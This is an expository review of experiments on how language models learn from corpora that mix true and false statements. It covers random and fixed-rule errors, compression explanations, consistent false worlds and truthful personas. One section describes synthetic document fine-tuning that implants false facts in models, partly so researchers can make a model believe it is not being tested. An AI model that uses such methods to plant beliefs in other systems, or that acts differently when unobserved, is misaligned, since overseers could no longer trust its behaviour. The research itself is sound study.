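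Greedy decoding favors the correct answer when the wrong answers differ from one another. With this method, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with a fixed false rule. The gap was widest for factoring, at 70.4% against 38.3%. At 12 million parameters, where the correct share shows no preference for correct answers, the models still solved 46.7% of all test problems after random errors and 31.7% after the false rule.

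## Falsehoods that follow one fixed rule

Suppose a witness answers yes/no questions and gives the wrong answer at rate e. If e is 0, a listener can believe everything. If e is 0.5, the answers are no more useful than coin flips. If e is 1, every answer is wrong, and the listener can recover the truth by reversing each one.

Information theory puts a number on this. When "yes" and "no" are equally likely in advance, each answer carries

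1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H(e), the binary entropy of e, measures the uncertainty about whether an answer is wrong. It is 0 bits when e is 0 or 1, and 1 bit when e is 0.5. A witness who is wrong 10% of the time provides 0.53 bits of information per answer, and so does one who is wrong 90% of the time.

A perfect liar is therefore as informative as a perfect witness, provided the listener knows which one is speaking. One question with a known answer reveals which. If a witness errs either 10% or 90% of the time, one test question shifts the odds between those two error rates by a factor of nine, and two questions with the same result shift them by a factor of 81. A listener who can't test the witness and assumes the wrong error rate will get about 90% of the answers wrong.

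When a question has many possible answers, how much a false answer reveals about the truth depends on how it was chosen. Suppose there are 100 equally likely answers, and a source always names the one listed after the true answer. A listener who knows this rule can step back one place and recover the truth, gaining log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the source instead picks one of the 99 wrong answers at random, the listener can only rule out the answer it gave, gaining about 0.014 bits. A fixed rule preserves all the information about the truth as long as it doesn't turn two different truths into the same falsehood. Random errors on their own contain almost no such information, though they are easier to outvote when mixed with correct answers.

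Suppose a corpus contains equal numbers of yes/no answers from a perfect witness and a perfect liar, unlabeled by speaker. An answer picked from it is wrong half the time, so it carries no information, although answers from either speaker alone would be fully informative. The fixed-rule corpora that language models have learned from are close to this mixture.

### Equal numbers of true and false solutions

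In Krestnikov's main fixed-rule corpus, each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a solution that follows a false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. A reader can narrow each problem to two answers but can't use their frequencies to choose between them. A model that matches those frequencies would answer correctly 50% of the time.

Models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters came close to that, with correct shares ranging from 43.5% to 48.8%. The false answers were slightly shorter, which probably explains most of the shortfall, since the range was 46.7% to 49.3% among answers of equal length. The 86-million-parameter model had reached 59.0% when the errors were random instead of following a fixed rule.

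If length causes the shortfall, changing how the model divides text into tokens should affect it. The original models used single-character tokens. When Krestnikov retrained the smallest one with tokens that can cover several characters, its pair accuracy rose from 43.5% to 49.3%. Pair accuracy is a reasonable measure here because each problem has only one wrong answer, so the probability of a false answer isn't split among several. On the second corpus, where each problem has either a correct or a false solution, the same change lowered pair accuracy slightly, from 47.2% to 45.9%. The evidence for the length explanation is mixed, but neither corpus suggests a preference for the truth.

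Larger models did no better. On the bigger corpus, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters had correct shares between 49.3% and 50.7%, even though models of these sizes can do the maths. Krestnikov lists as a limitation that they were trained on less than half of the corpus.

### When the false rule is more common

If the model only matches frequencies, it should switch from the true rule to the false one as soon as the false one becomes more common. Krestnikov tested this with 3.5-million-parameter models on the second corpus.

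| Solutions that follow the false rule | Pairs in which the model finds the false answer likelier | Information per solution for a reader who knows the proportion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 52.8% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 72.2% | 0.03 bits |
| 70% | 85.3% | 0.12 bits |
| 80% | 90.4% | 0.28 bits |

A model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would assign the false answer a higher probability in every pair once that answer made up more than 50% of the examples, but the small models' estimates are too rough for that. The experiment clearly shows the direction of the effect but not how much probability the false answers received, and nobody has repeated it with the larger models.

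The last column is 1 − H(e) again. It applies to a reader who can work out both candidate answers for a problem and knows what fraction of the solutions are false. For that reader, a corpus that is 80% false is more useful than one that is 60% false, because choosing the opposite of the given answer is correct more often. But the model becomes less accurate over the same range, because it is trained to predict the text, which is usually false.

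Random errors don't have this effect on the ranking. Even when 90% of solutions contained random errors, the same kind of model ranked the correct solution higher in 59.9% of pairs, which is consistent with frequency matching.

### The compression account

Krestnikov originally explained the difference between random and fixed-rule errors by how well each kind compresses. This explanation draws on the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) illustrate the principle in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* with two people, Alice and Bob. Bob has a list of questions, and Alice wants to send him the answers in as few bits as possible. She can first send a rule, then whatever else Bob needs to get the answers right. A more complicated rule is worth sending only if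 it shortens the second part of the message by more bits than it adds to the first.

For a corpus with true and false answers to n problems, Krestnikov writes the total as

L(T₁) + L(T₂) + L(z₁, …, zₙ) + Σ L(aᵢ | T_zᵢ)

where L is a length in bits. T₁ is the set of true rules and T₂ is whatever generates the false answers. Each zᵢ is a label for one answer, recording whether it came from T₁ or T₂. The last term is the cost of the answers aᵢ themselves once Bob knows where each one came from.

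Suppose there are 1,000 answers, 500 from a true rule and 500 from a false one. Each rule takes 100 bits to describe, and the labels take 1 bit each. Bob can calculate the answers himself, so Alice sends only the rules and labels, which take 100 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,200 bits. Now suppose the generator instead picks each false answer at random from 16 possibilities. Alice has no false rule to send, but she needs 4 bits for each of the 500 false answers, so the total is 100 + 1,000 + 2,000 = 3,100 bits. The whole increase comes from the false answers, which now take 2,000 bits instead of 100.

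Krestnikov drew three predictions from this, all for corpora in which correct and false answers are equally common.

| How the generator makes false answers | Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | Correct answers get more than half the probability | True at 86 million parameters, but not for smaller models on the main corpus |
| By one fixed rule, about as simple as the true one | Correct and false answers get about the same | True, with one exception |
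| By one of several fixed rules, chosen at random for each problem | Recording which rule applies costs extra bits, so correct answers regain an advantage | False. The correct share went from 47.9% with one rule to 38.7% with ten |

The low figure for ten rules doesn't support the prediction, and probably arises because the smallest model tends to spread probability over wrong answers. The even split under one fixed rule is weak support for the compression account, because frequency matching also predicts it. The remaining evidence is the result for random errors, which appears in the main corpus at only one model size. Krestnikov now offers compression as one interpretation of the difference between random and fixed-rule errors, and says the experiments don't measure compression.

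There is also a problem with the reasoning, because an ideal compressor would match frequencies in all three cases. Half of the answers in the example come from the false rule, so Alice needs the fewest bits for the labels if she treats true and false as equally likely. A code that favoured the truth would take more than 1,000 bits. This holds however many bits the false answers take, because those bits are sent in addition to the labels and don't change how many answers are false. Only a learner that falls short of the ideal could prefer the truth, for instance one that saves effort by learning the true rule and learning the false answers badly.

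It isn't obvious that a neural network economises in this way. The training penalty, −log p, is the number of bits needed to send a token using the model's probabilities (if the logarithm is base 2). Training therefore shortens the second part of Alice's message, but the penalty doesn't count the length of the first part, the description of the model. Networks would have to favour simple rules for some other reason, and Yang and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether this kind of reasoning holds for networks with far more parameters than they need.

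### Where description length has made good predictions

Description length predicted networks' behaviour well in one image task. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image also had a colour that often agreed with the right answer, and a small watermark from a bank of patterns. Colour is easy to learn but unreliable. The watermarks predict the answer well within the training data, but using them requires a network to memorise many patterns, and the link can fail on new kinds of images.

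The researchers estimated the description length of each cue from how quickly a network could learn it in isolation. The description of a rule has a fixed length, while the description of its mistakes grows with every extra image. Networks should therefore use a simple cue on a small dataset and a complicated cue that predicts the training labels better on a large one, whether or not that cue is reliable elsewhere. The two lengths together give the dataset size at which the switch should happen. More data moved the networks from colour to the digit's shape in one set of experiments, and from shape to the watermarks in another. Marty and colleagues found a correlation of 0.976 across their configurations between the predicted dataset sizes and those at which networks actually changed cues. The networks changed gradually, whereas the theory predicts that they drop one cue entirely and take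 up the other.

Those networks could predict the same label from either colour or shape, so they could stop using one if the other worked better. But in Krestnikov's half-false corpora, the true rule explains half of the solutions and the false rule explains the other half, so a model that dropped the false rule would predict half of its training text badly.

Krestnikov also tried to measure compressibility directly by running gzip, a common file compression program, on the correct and false solutions. Across nine conditions, a larger gap in compressed size went with higher pair accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.67, which was not statistically significant). But four of the nine conditions used several false rules. Adding rules makes the false text more varied and so harder to compress. It also divides the false probability among the rules, which raises pair accuracy even if the model has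 no preference. When Krestnikov replaced pair accuracy with the correct share for one, two, three, five and ten rules, the correlation changed sign to −0.90, though with only five points this could be chance. Gzip also detects repeated strings of characters, not rules of arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to what would be easy to predict for a model that has learned the rule.

### Making the false rule longer

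A more direct test is to increase the information needed to encode the false rule and see whether the model becomes less likely to follow it. Krestnikov built a series of corpora, called a ladder, in which the false rule stores 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. The model can't tell from a problem which constant the generator will use. Each step up the ladder therefore lengthens the false rule and adds to the information needed to record which constant applies to each problem. If either increase pushed the model towards the truth, the correct share should rise.

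These are the results for the 86-million-parameter models, averaged over four runs.

| Constants in the false rule | Correct share, counting every listed false answer | Correct share, counting only the false answer in the corpus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 51.9% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 52.6% | 67.2% |
| 64 | 51.3% | 71.8% |

With all the false answers counted, the correct share is about the same for 4, 16 and 64 constants, and lower than for one. The rise in the last column, which resembles the one the compression account predicted, comes from comparing the correct answer with only one false answer. That comparison ignores the probability the model gives to false answers that other constants would have produced, and this ignored probability grows with the number of constants.

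The correct share fell steeply in the smaller models, from 62.6% to 22.3% at 3.5 million parameters. However, leakage to unseen wrong answers is severe at that size and could explain the fall. There is hardly any leakage at 86 million parameters.

The result may be flat partly because storing a constant takes few bits. If each takes 8 bits, 64 of them take 512 bits, and a model stores them once for thousands of problems. Choosing among 64 constants would take up to 6 bits for every false solution, which is far more in total. But these extra bits can also leave the balance between true and false unchanged, for the same reason that Alice's labels take 1 bit each whatever the false answers are like.

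### Making the lie predictable

Krestnikov also tested lies that vary from problem to problem but that a model can predict. Each false answer is the correct product plus one of ten constants, and one digit of the problem determines which constant. If the constant for the digit 3 is 7, for example, every false answer to a problem where that digit is 3 is too high by 7. A model that learns which constant goes with each digit can work out the lie for a problem it has never seen.

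At 474 million parameters, the correct share was about 55% with random errors and 43% with the predictable lie, although the generator made half the solutions correct in both cases. Of the several attempts to change the correct share by altering the structure of the lie, only this one moved it far in the expected direction.

However, the correct share fell below 50%, the level expected from a model that had learned the table perfectly and matched frequencies. The compression account gives no reason for it to go lower. The model had not learned the table perfectly either. It still favoured the correct answer over the lie it was supposed to be adopting, by 65% to 35% when only those two answers are compared. Together with the correct share, this implies that roughly 43% of the probability on the listed answers went to the correct answer, 23% to the lie selected by the rule and 34% to the other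 wrong answers.

The correct share may be low because the model was less sure of the correct answer, so it doesn't show that the model preferred the false rule. Krestnikov makes this point and adds that the two corpora contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at the underlying arithmetic.

Krestnikov then made the lie harder to predict by letting two or three digits choose the constant. If a model knew the ten constants but not which one applied, the correct answer would get about 91% of the probability divided between it and the selected lie. The measured figure was 65% with one digit, 89% with two and 92% with three, so the models learned little of the two-digit table and apparently nothing of the three-digit one. Over the same series, the correct share rose back to about 50%, which fits the idea that predictability had lowered it. One might have expected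 it to return to the 55% that random errors gave once the lie was unpredictable, but it didn't.

Larger models were no better at learning the one-digit table. At 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer still had 64% of the combined probability of the correct answer and the selected lie.

A fixed rule has the same effect as random errors if the model can't use it to predict the false answer from the question. In a further condition, the false answer depended on a hash of the numbers in the problem, a calculation that scrambles its input too thoroughly for the model to learn. The same problem would always get the same false answer, but at 474 million parameters the correct share was 49.1%, close to the 49.6% for random errors. (Both figures include answers of unequal length, which is why the one for random errors is below 55%.)

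### A fixed rule that did lose ground

The ladder's lowest step, with a single stored constant, is an ordinary fixed-rule falsehood. Each problem has one false answer, which is as common as the correct one. By the reasoning that worked for a(b + c) = ab + c, the correct share should have been 50%. It was higher at every model size, with 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters, 63.0% at 12 million, 57.5% at 26 million and 55.6% at 86 million.

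The usual measurement problems don't explain this result. Correct and false answers differed in length by at most 0.044 tokens on average, and comparing only answers of equal length changed the results by no more than 1.1 percentage points. There was also only one false answer, so the false probability wasn't split among several. Krestnikov reports the result as an exception to the prediction that neither correct nor false answers are favored when the falsehoods follow a fixed rule.

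This false answer may be harder to calculate. If the model has to find the correct result and then alter it, a small model will sometimes get the second step wrong and put probability on a number that is neither the correct answer nor the listed lie. The correct share excludes these errors, so the lie loses probability and the truth appears to gain. Larger models would make fewer of them, which would fit the decline from about 63% to 55.6%. By contrast, the rule a(b + c) = ab + c leaves out a multiplication, so it is no harder to follow than the true rule. This explanation is a guess that the shares alone can't confirm.

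If difficulty is the cause, an even split occurs when the true and false rules are about equally hard to apply, and a designer could shift it either way by choosing a different rule. Krestnikov's main corpora cover only school mathematics and use one false rule for each type of problem. Testing this explanation would require many false rules of known difficulty, answers matched for length, and models large enough to follow all of the rules reliably.

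## Falsehoods that form a consistent alternative world

Under the false rule a × b = a × (b − 1), 7 × 5 equals 28. Dividing 28 by 5 should then give back 7, but ordinary division gives 5.6. A writer who wants to keep the false multiplication therefore also has to change division, so that dividing by 5 means dividing by 4. The rule also makes 5 × 7 equal 30, so the writer must delete every statement that the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

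In a globally consistent falsehood, someone has also changed every statement connected to the false one, so the answers to inverse questions ("what times 5 is 28?") and any separate check in the text agree with it. The work this takes depends on the number of connected statements.

### One false birth year

Ruth was born in 1930. She had Daniel in 1955, Clara in 1958 and Peter in 1961, and Clara had a daughter, Nina, in 1984. Suppose a corpus about this family moves Clara's birth to 1948. Ignoring months, these statements have to change:

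| Statement | True family | False family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clara's year of birth | 1958 | 1948 |
| Ruth's age when Clara was born | 28 | 18 |
| Ruth's age when she first became a mother | 25 | 18 |
| Clara's age when Nina was born | 26 | 36 |
| Age gap between Clara and Daniel | Daniel is 3 years older | Clara is 7 years older |
| Age gap between Clara and Peter | Clara is 3 years older | Clara is 13 years older |
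| Ruth's eldest child | Daniel | Clara |
| Ruth's second child | Clara | Daniel |
| Year Clara turned 18 | 1976 | 1966 |
| Ruth's child born in 1958 | Clara | nobody |

Changing Clara's birth year from 1958 to 1948 requires nine further changes to keep the account consistent. If the writer changes only the date, a reader can both notice the error and correct it, because Clara's age at Nina's birth, her mother's age when Clara was born and the age gaps between Clara and her brothers all give 1958. If the writer changes all ten statements, the same calculations give 1948.

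A smaller falsehood requires fewer changes to stay consistent. Moving Clara's birth to 1957 doesn't affect the order of the children, and only seven of the ten statements change. Moving it to 1925 would put her birth before her mother's, so the writer would also have to change Ruth's birth year and everything that depends on it.

A larger family also gives the writer more statements to change, although they are a smaller fraction of the total. Five people have ten age gaps between them, four of which involve Clara. Twenty people have 190, 19 of which involve her.

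It can be simpler to change everything at once. If the writer moves the whole family back ten years, every date changes but the ages, gaps and birth orders stay the same. Problems arise only where the text connects the family to something outside it. If Nina was born in the year of the 1984 Los Angeles Olympics, the writer has to move the Olympics to 1974 or cut the sentence that mentions them.

A program that calculates every statement from a table of birth years can easily keep a falsehood consistent by changing one entry and regenerating the corpus. Consistency is harder to achieve for anyone who has to edit existing text, or who adds false text to a large body of true text that nobody can edit.

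### Swapped names and inverted rules

A model that has only memorised how often each answer follows each question will treat an isolated wrong date the same way as a carefully supported one.

Krestnikov came closest to testing a consistent false world with the Wikipedia paragraphs that replaced France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo. The models assigned a higher probability to the true version of a paragraph than to the altered one in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. Frequency matching predicts about 50% if the two versions are equally common. The names may explain some of the small shortfall, since "Japan" is one letter shorter than "France".

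On their own, the altered paragraphs describe a world that could exist. "Tokyo lies on the Seine" and "Japan borders Germany" are consistent because they are true sentences about Paris and France with the names changed. This works only if no two places end up with the same name. If Paris becomes Tokyo and Tokyo keeps its name, a flight from Paris to Tokyo becomes a flight from Tokyo to Tokyo. Swapping the two names avoids this problem.

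The altered paragraphs conflict with ordinary text about Japan, which describes a chain of islands with no land borders. A reader who finds both in one corpus can tell that "Japan" can't be the same country throughout, but can't tell which version is true. The results don't show whether the models detected the conflict, because a model that only matched frequencies would score about the same.

Krestnikov's invented world of animals, plants, minerals and potions is a cleaner case because no outside text about it exists. It has 50 entities and 15 rules that determine what happens to them. In one corpus, half of the outcomes were wrong at random, and the models preferred the true outcome in 57.7% of pairs. In the other, half of the examples followed an alternative set of rules with the thresholds inverted, so that, for instance, cool crystals glow and hot ones don't. Models trained on that corpus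 preferred the true outcome in 46.6% of pairs.

The false rules in this world can probably all be true at once, because each outcome depends only on the properties of one entity. For the same reason, keeping the rules consistent took almost no extra work in the generator, so the experiment can't show what happens when many statements constrain one another.

Neither figure is strong evidence. The 57.7% is an average of results that, in the March version, ranged from 68.7% for minerals to 49.1% for potions. Krestnikov now describes the pair accuracies outside the main experiments as uncontrolled, and estimates that they overstate the excess over chance by a factor of three or four, which would reduce 7.7 points to two or three. For the inverted rules, the March version also compared the average penalty on true and false outcomes, and by that measure the models slightly favoured the true ones.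 Krestnikov called the result inconclusive.

### When the text checks the false rule

Krestnikov also generated solutions that end with a check, such as multiplying two numbers and then dividing to get back to the first. Krestnikov deliberately made the falsehood inconsistent with the text around it by using the false rule in the main calculation and true arithmetic in the check. The check gives a discrepancy of zero after a correct solution, but after a false one the discrepancy depends on the details of the problem. For example, 28 ÷ 5 falls short of 7 by 1.4.

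In the March version, pair accuracy with these checks was 70.9% for models with 3.5 million parameters, 64.2% for those with 11 million and 60.6% for those with 86 million. Krestnikov concluded at the time that verification restores a preference for the truth.

Frequency matching could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gives the true rule and the false rule a probability of 0.5 each. If it follows the true rule, it can assign nearly all its probability to the check finding zero. If it follows the false rule, it can't calculate the discrepancy, so it spreads its probability evenly over ten possible numbers. The complete solution then has a probability of about 0.5 if correct and 0.05 if false. The correct solution therefore scores much higher in the comparison, even though the model would follow the false rule half the time. Larger models should be better at calculating the discrepancy,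 which would explain why pair accuracy falls as the models grow.

Krestnikov never measured the correct share for these problems. Even that measure would need care here, because the generator would write only one discrepancy after each false solution, and a list containing only that ending would miss the probability the model gives to the other nine. It would be better to add up the probabilities of all ten endings, or to compare the two rules before the check begins.

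In the March version, the smallest models were trained on solutions with checks and then tested on ordinary problems without them. They preferred the correct answer in only 43.3% of pairs, which suggests that the checks did not change which rule the models favoured. Krestnikov has since corrected the baselines for this experiment, so the exact number may no longer be accurate.

The March version also gives the smallest models' results for each type of problem:

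| Problem | How the solution checks itself | Pair accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | Undoes each step in reverse | 95.8% |
| Factoring | Evaluates both forms at one value of x | 89.9% |
| Linear equation | Puts the solution back into the equation | 88.2% |
| Quadratic equation | Puts the roots back into the equation | 60.5% |
| Derivative | Compares it with the slope between two nearby points | 53.4% |
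| Tangent line | Compares the line with the curve at a nearby point | 34.8% |

The two lowest scores come from the approximate checks. A tangent line diverges from its curve even when the solution is correct, so correct solutions also leave a discrepancy and are no longer easier to predict than incorrect ones. Quadratic equations don't fit this explanation, because substituting the correct roots gives exactly zero.

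Contradicting the false rule did not by itself raise pair accuracy. In another experiment in the March version, false solutions included predictions such as 10 × 5 = 40, and some were followed by an observation that someone had counted 50 items. Models trained on these solutions still scored about 49% on ordinary problems without observations. The false prediction always falls short by the first of the two numbers, so the conflict between prediction and observation is as regular as the rule. Krestnikov then added a different excuse for each failure ("5 is prime, so we add the base once more"). These excuses should have been much harder to predict, but the models scored 48.2%.

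Krestnikov also tried adding related problems that were always solved correctly. The base corpus contained equal numbers of true and false derivatives, and the extra problems used true derivatives, for example to find tangent lines. In the March version, pair accuracy on derivatives rose from 35.2% with no extra problems to 39.4% when they made up a tenth of the corpus and 56.0% at a quarter, then fell to 45.4% at half. Krestnikov suggests that at half, the extra problems crowded out the ordinary ones. The rise is hard to interpret because every extra problem is also another example of the true rule, so the models may simply have followed the more common rule.

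### Implanting a false fact in a model that knows better

Commercial language models have already been trained on far more true text than any experimenter can edit. Researchers sometimes want such a model to believe something false anyway, for instance that nobody is testing it, to see how it behaves. They usually use synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training the model further on generated documents that presuppose the false statement.

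*Believe It or Not* is the most thorough test of this method. For each false fact, the researchers first wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true, partly to settle the falsehood's consequences in advance. For example, if gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, the description can state whether the year is still the same length. A language model then produced about 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world.

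The researchers mixed the false documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and used the mixture to train Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each false document, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations.

They chose 24 false facts in four classes, according to how strongly the model's existing knowledge opposed them:

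| Class | Example | What the model had already read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Shortly before the data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Specialist writing |
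| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | A large part of physics |

For comparison, they also tried simply telling the model the false fact in its instructions, and a method that edits selected parameters directly.

The researchers first tested whether the model used a false fact when nobody mentioned it. One such fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked the model to write software for a smart oven, to describe safety procedures in a commercial kitchen, and to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Models trained on the documents generally answered as if the false temperature were right. So did models that had only been told the false temperature, while direct editing mostly failed.

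The second test was whether models would keep the false fact under pressure. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that asserted the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Models that had only been told the fact often gave it up. Models trained on documents usually kept it, except when it was egregious, and some tried to persuade their opponent that it was true. Letting a 32-billion-parameter model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

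Finally, the researchers trained probes on the model's activations for ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted ones. Outside the egregious class, the probes usually classified the implanted fact as true and the real fact as false. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained the probes on implanted facts as well, and tested them on topics the probes had not seen. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed every false event dated after the model's training cutoff and three of the five dated shortly before it.

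A probe may pick out an implanted falsehood for reasons unrelated to whether the model believes it. The generated documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web text, and the strict probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed. The researchers implanted true facts in the same way to guard against this, but that may not remove every difference.

The model can also use a false claim in one task and reject it in another. After training on the inverse cube law, it used the law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage stating it. The model had evidently kept its original knowledge, and the form of the question affected which version it used.

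### How far an implanted fact spreads

In a consistent world, accepting a falsehood means accepting its consequences. An experiment on two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, tested this with three implanted falsehoods: wrong instructions for baking cakes, a newly discovered dwarf planet, and the claim that the results of calculations depend on where you are. A probe estimated, from 0 to 1, how strongly each model represented a statement as true. The test included both the falsehoods and statements that they made more likely. For example, if astronomers had found a new dwarf planet, schools would probably have updated their science lessons.

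The smaller model tended to learn a falsehood's consequences along with the falsehood. Training on the baking documents raised the score of the false instructions by 0.53 and of related statements by 0.27. In the larger model, the score of the false instructions rose by 0.38 but that of related statements fell by 0.02, so the falsehood did not spread. Location-dependent mathematics did spread in the larger model, where the score of related statements rose by 0.16 and that of their negations fell by 0.26. Each group contained only 20 statements, so small differences mean little.

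The smaller model's scores for unrelated statements also changed, so some of its apparent consistency may have been a more general shift in what it rated as true. The larger model's scores for those statements mostly stayed the same.

Both models became worse at telling plain truths from plain falsehoods. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the average scores of true and false statements was 0.88 before training and between 0.67 and 0.78 afterwards. Training on ordinary dialogues barely changed the gap, but training on worked maths problems reduced it to 0.75, so falsehood alone can't explain the damage. Training on an unfamiliar kind of text may be enough to cause it.

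Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a related side effect in models trained on documents about a single false fact. These models became worse at judging whether something was real or fictional when asked about real entities, famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and newly made-up names. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed.

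They mainly wanted to avoid training a new model for every falsehood, so they trained one 8-billion-parameter model on documents about many facts, with each document preceded by a tag stating the fact it assumed. They could then put a new false fact in the tag and see whether the model adopted it. They counted only answers that used the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

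This model was not trained on any documents about the new fact, so it had to generate the rest of the false world itself. In the responses that Sutradhar and Roger print, it cites invented authorities in support and describes the true account as out of date. It kept more of its ability to separate real things from invented ones than the models trained on a single falsehood did. When the researchers translated its activations into words, terms such as "false" and "wrong" came up no more often than for true facts.

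However, the model gave up its falsehoods more often in two tests than models trained on thousands of documents about one falsehood. In the first test, the researchers asked questions that took the truth for granted. For example, after telling the model that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, they mentioned that the city is on the Atlantic coast and asked about ferry routes. In the second, they told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted it. Egregious facts were again among the least likely to survive repeated challenge. So were events from after the model's training data, although these had been the easiest to implant with documents. Because the model had no earlier knowledge of those events, it tended to attribute them to the tag.

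### A small lie in a large body of true text

A false fact can persist in a model trained on a great deal of true text, even when much of that text implies the opposite. It persists best when little of the text bears on it. The four classes of false fact in *Believe It or Not* range roughly from facts that nothing in the training data contradicts to one that conflicts with most of physics, and the implanted beliefs become more fragile as the conflict increases.

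An egregious falsehood may be harder to implant because it conflicts with more derived facts, but it also conflicts with direct statements of the truth that appeared many times in the model's training data. The frequency of those statements alone might explain the difficulty. The false documents also have an advantage, because the model is trained on 40,000 of them about a single point after its original training has finished.

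Researchers could use an invented family to separate these explanations. They could train models from scratch on corpora that give Clara's birth year as 1948 and 1958 equally often, and vary only how many of the other statements imply 1958. If the models became more likely to answer 1958 as the number of those statements rose, they would be using the connections between facts, because the two dates would still be equally common.

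## What a model learns when falsehoods cluster by source

In Krestnikov's corpora, a false solution to one problem doesn't make the next solution more or less likely to be false. Ordinary text is different because a website that gets one fact about vaccines wrong will probably get others wrong too, so a model that detects the first mistake can better predict the rest of the page.

Suppose half the documents in a corpus come from writers who are right 90% of the time, and half from writers who are right 10% of the time. Every question has one true answer and one false one, and nothing in the text identifies the writer. Even a reader who knows all the true answers has only even odds of guessing what the first statement will be. If it turns out to be true, there is a 90% chance that the writer is a reliable one, and the chance that the next statement is true is

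0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If the first statement is false, the chance that the next one is true is 0.18. Uncertainty about the next answer falls from 1 bit to 0.68 bits after one statement, and to 0.50 bits after two that are both true or both false. Knowing the writer's type would reduce it only to 0.47 bits. The questions can be unrelated, as long as the same writer answers them.

The same reasoning applies to anything that stays constant through a document, such as its topic or language. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie and Liang, 2021) argues that a model has to infer a hidden concept running through a document to continue it coherently. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that models trained on text from a mixture of sources necessarily adapt to what they have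 read so far. A model can infer reliability in the same way.

Ravfogel and colleagues' truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. They tested it on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events by whether they happened. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label had not happened. In 0.09% of pairs from the same article, neither event had happened, about twice the 0.044% expected if such events were scattered at random. So if one event in an article did not happen, the chance that another did not happen rises from about 2% to 4%. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a statement about an event that didn't happen can be true, as in "The two sides never signed the treaty."

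### Speakers who are right about different things

No source is right about everything, so a model can't learn what is true in general by learning to imitate one of them. The persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues is that reliable sources resemble one another, for instance in how formally they write or in the facts they agree on. A model can then represent them as a group, which the researchers call a truthful persona, and extend what it has learned about some members to others. (The word also has a narrower use. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents.)

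Joshi and colleagues tested the hypothesis with their arithmetic corpus, in which each operator has a true and a false meaning. Every line names a speaker and gives one equation. One version has four speakers, A to D, and between 8 and 20 operators. For each operator, A and B use the true meaning with a probability between 0.8 and 1, while C and D use it with a probability between 0 and 0.2. In the comparison version, each speaker is truthful about a different set of operators, so there is no truthful group. The researchers trained a small four-layer transformer from scratch on each version.

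They then trained a probe to predict, from the model's activations at the equals sign, whether the model would give the true answer. They trained the probe on half of the operators and tested it on the other half. It scored higher when the corpus had a truthful group, and its scores varied more when there was none.

That fits the hypothesis, but a simpler explanation would also account for it. Every line includes the speaker's name. If the activations encode that name, the probe only has to learn that A and B are usually right and C and D usually wrong, whether or not the model has ever grouped A and B together. This shortcut is not available in the comparison version.

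Another experiment tests the grouping more directly, with seven speakers and four operators. In the training data, speakers A, B and C use all four operators, but D, E, F and G use only three. Truthfulness increases across these last four speakers, from D, who usually gives false answers on all three operators, to G, who usually gives true ones. The researchers then test which answer the model predicts for each of the four on the operator they haven't used.

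When A and B were truthful about everything and C about nothing, the model expected a true answer from G and a false one from D. These results were fairly stable over ten runs with different operator definitions, while those for E and F varied more. The researchers then changed only A, B and C, making each truthful about two of the four operators. Now the model expected a false answer from G, the most truthful of D, E, F and G. The model seems to have followed the speaker most similar to G, who shared G's true answers on two operators but gave false answers on the fourth. Both corpora included the true answer to every operator, but the second lacked a group of speakers to connect those answers.

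### The model computes both answers

A model could handle unreliable speakers by working out who is speaking and then calculating only the answer that speaker would give. Joshi and colleagues found signs that it calculates both. They trained one probe to read the true answer from the final layer just before the model answers, and another to read the false answer. (Each probe predicted only the first digit on which the two answers differ.)

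| Speaker | Probe reads the true answer | Probe reads the false answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D, usually false | 92.7% | 96.4% |
| E | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| F | 97.8% | 90.8% |
| G, usually true | 100% | 79.3% |

Control probes, which looked for the answer to an unrelated operator, scored between 24% and 48%. The answer that suits the speaker is somewhat easier to read, but the other answer can be read too. These results are for unseen combinations of speaker and operator, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

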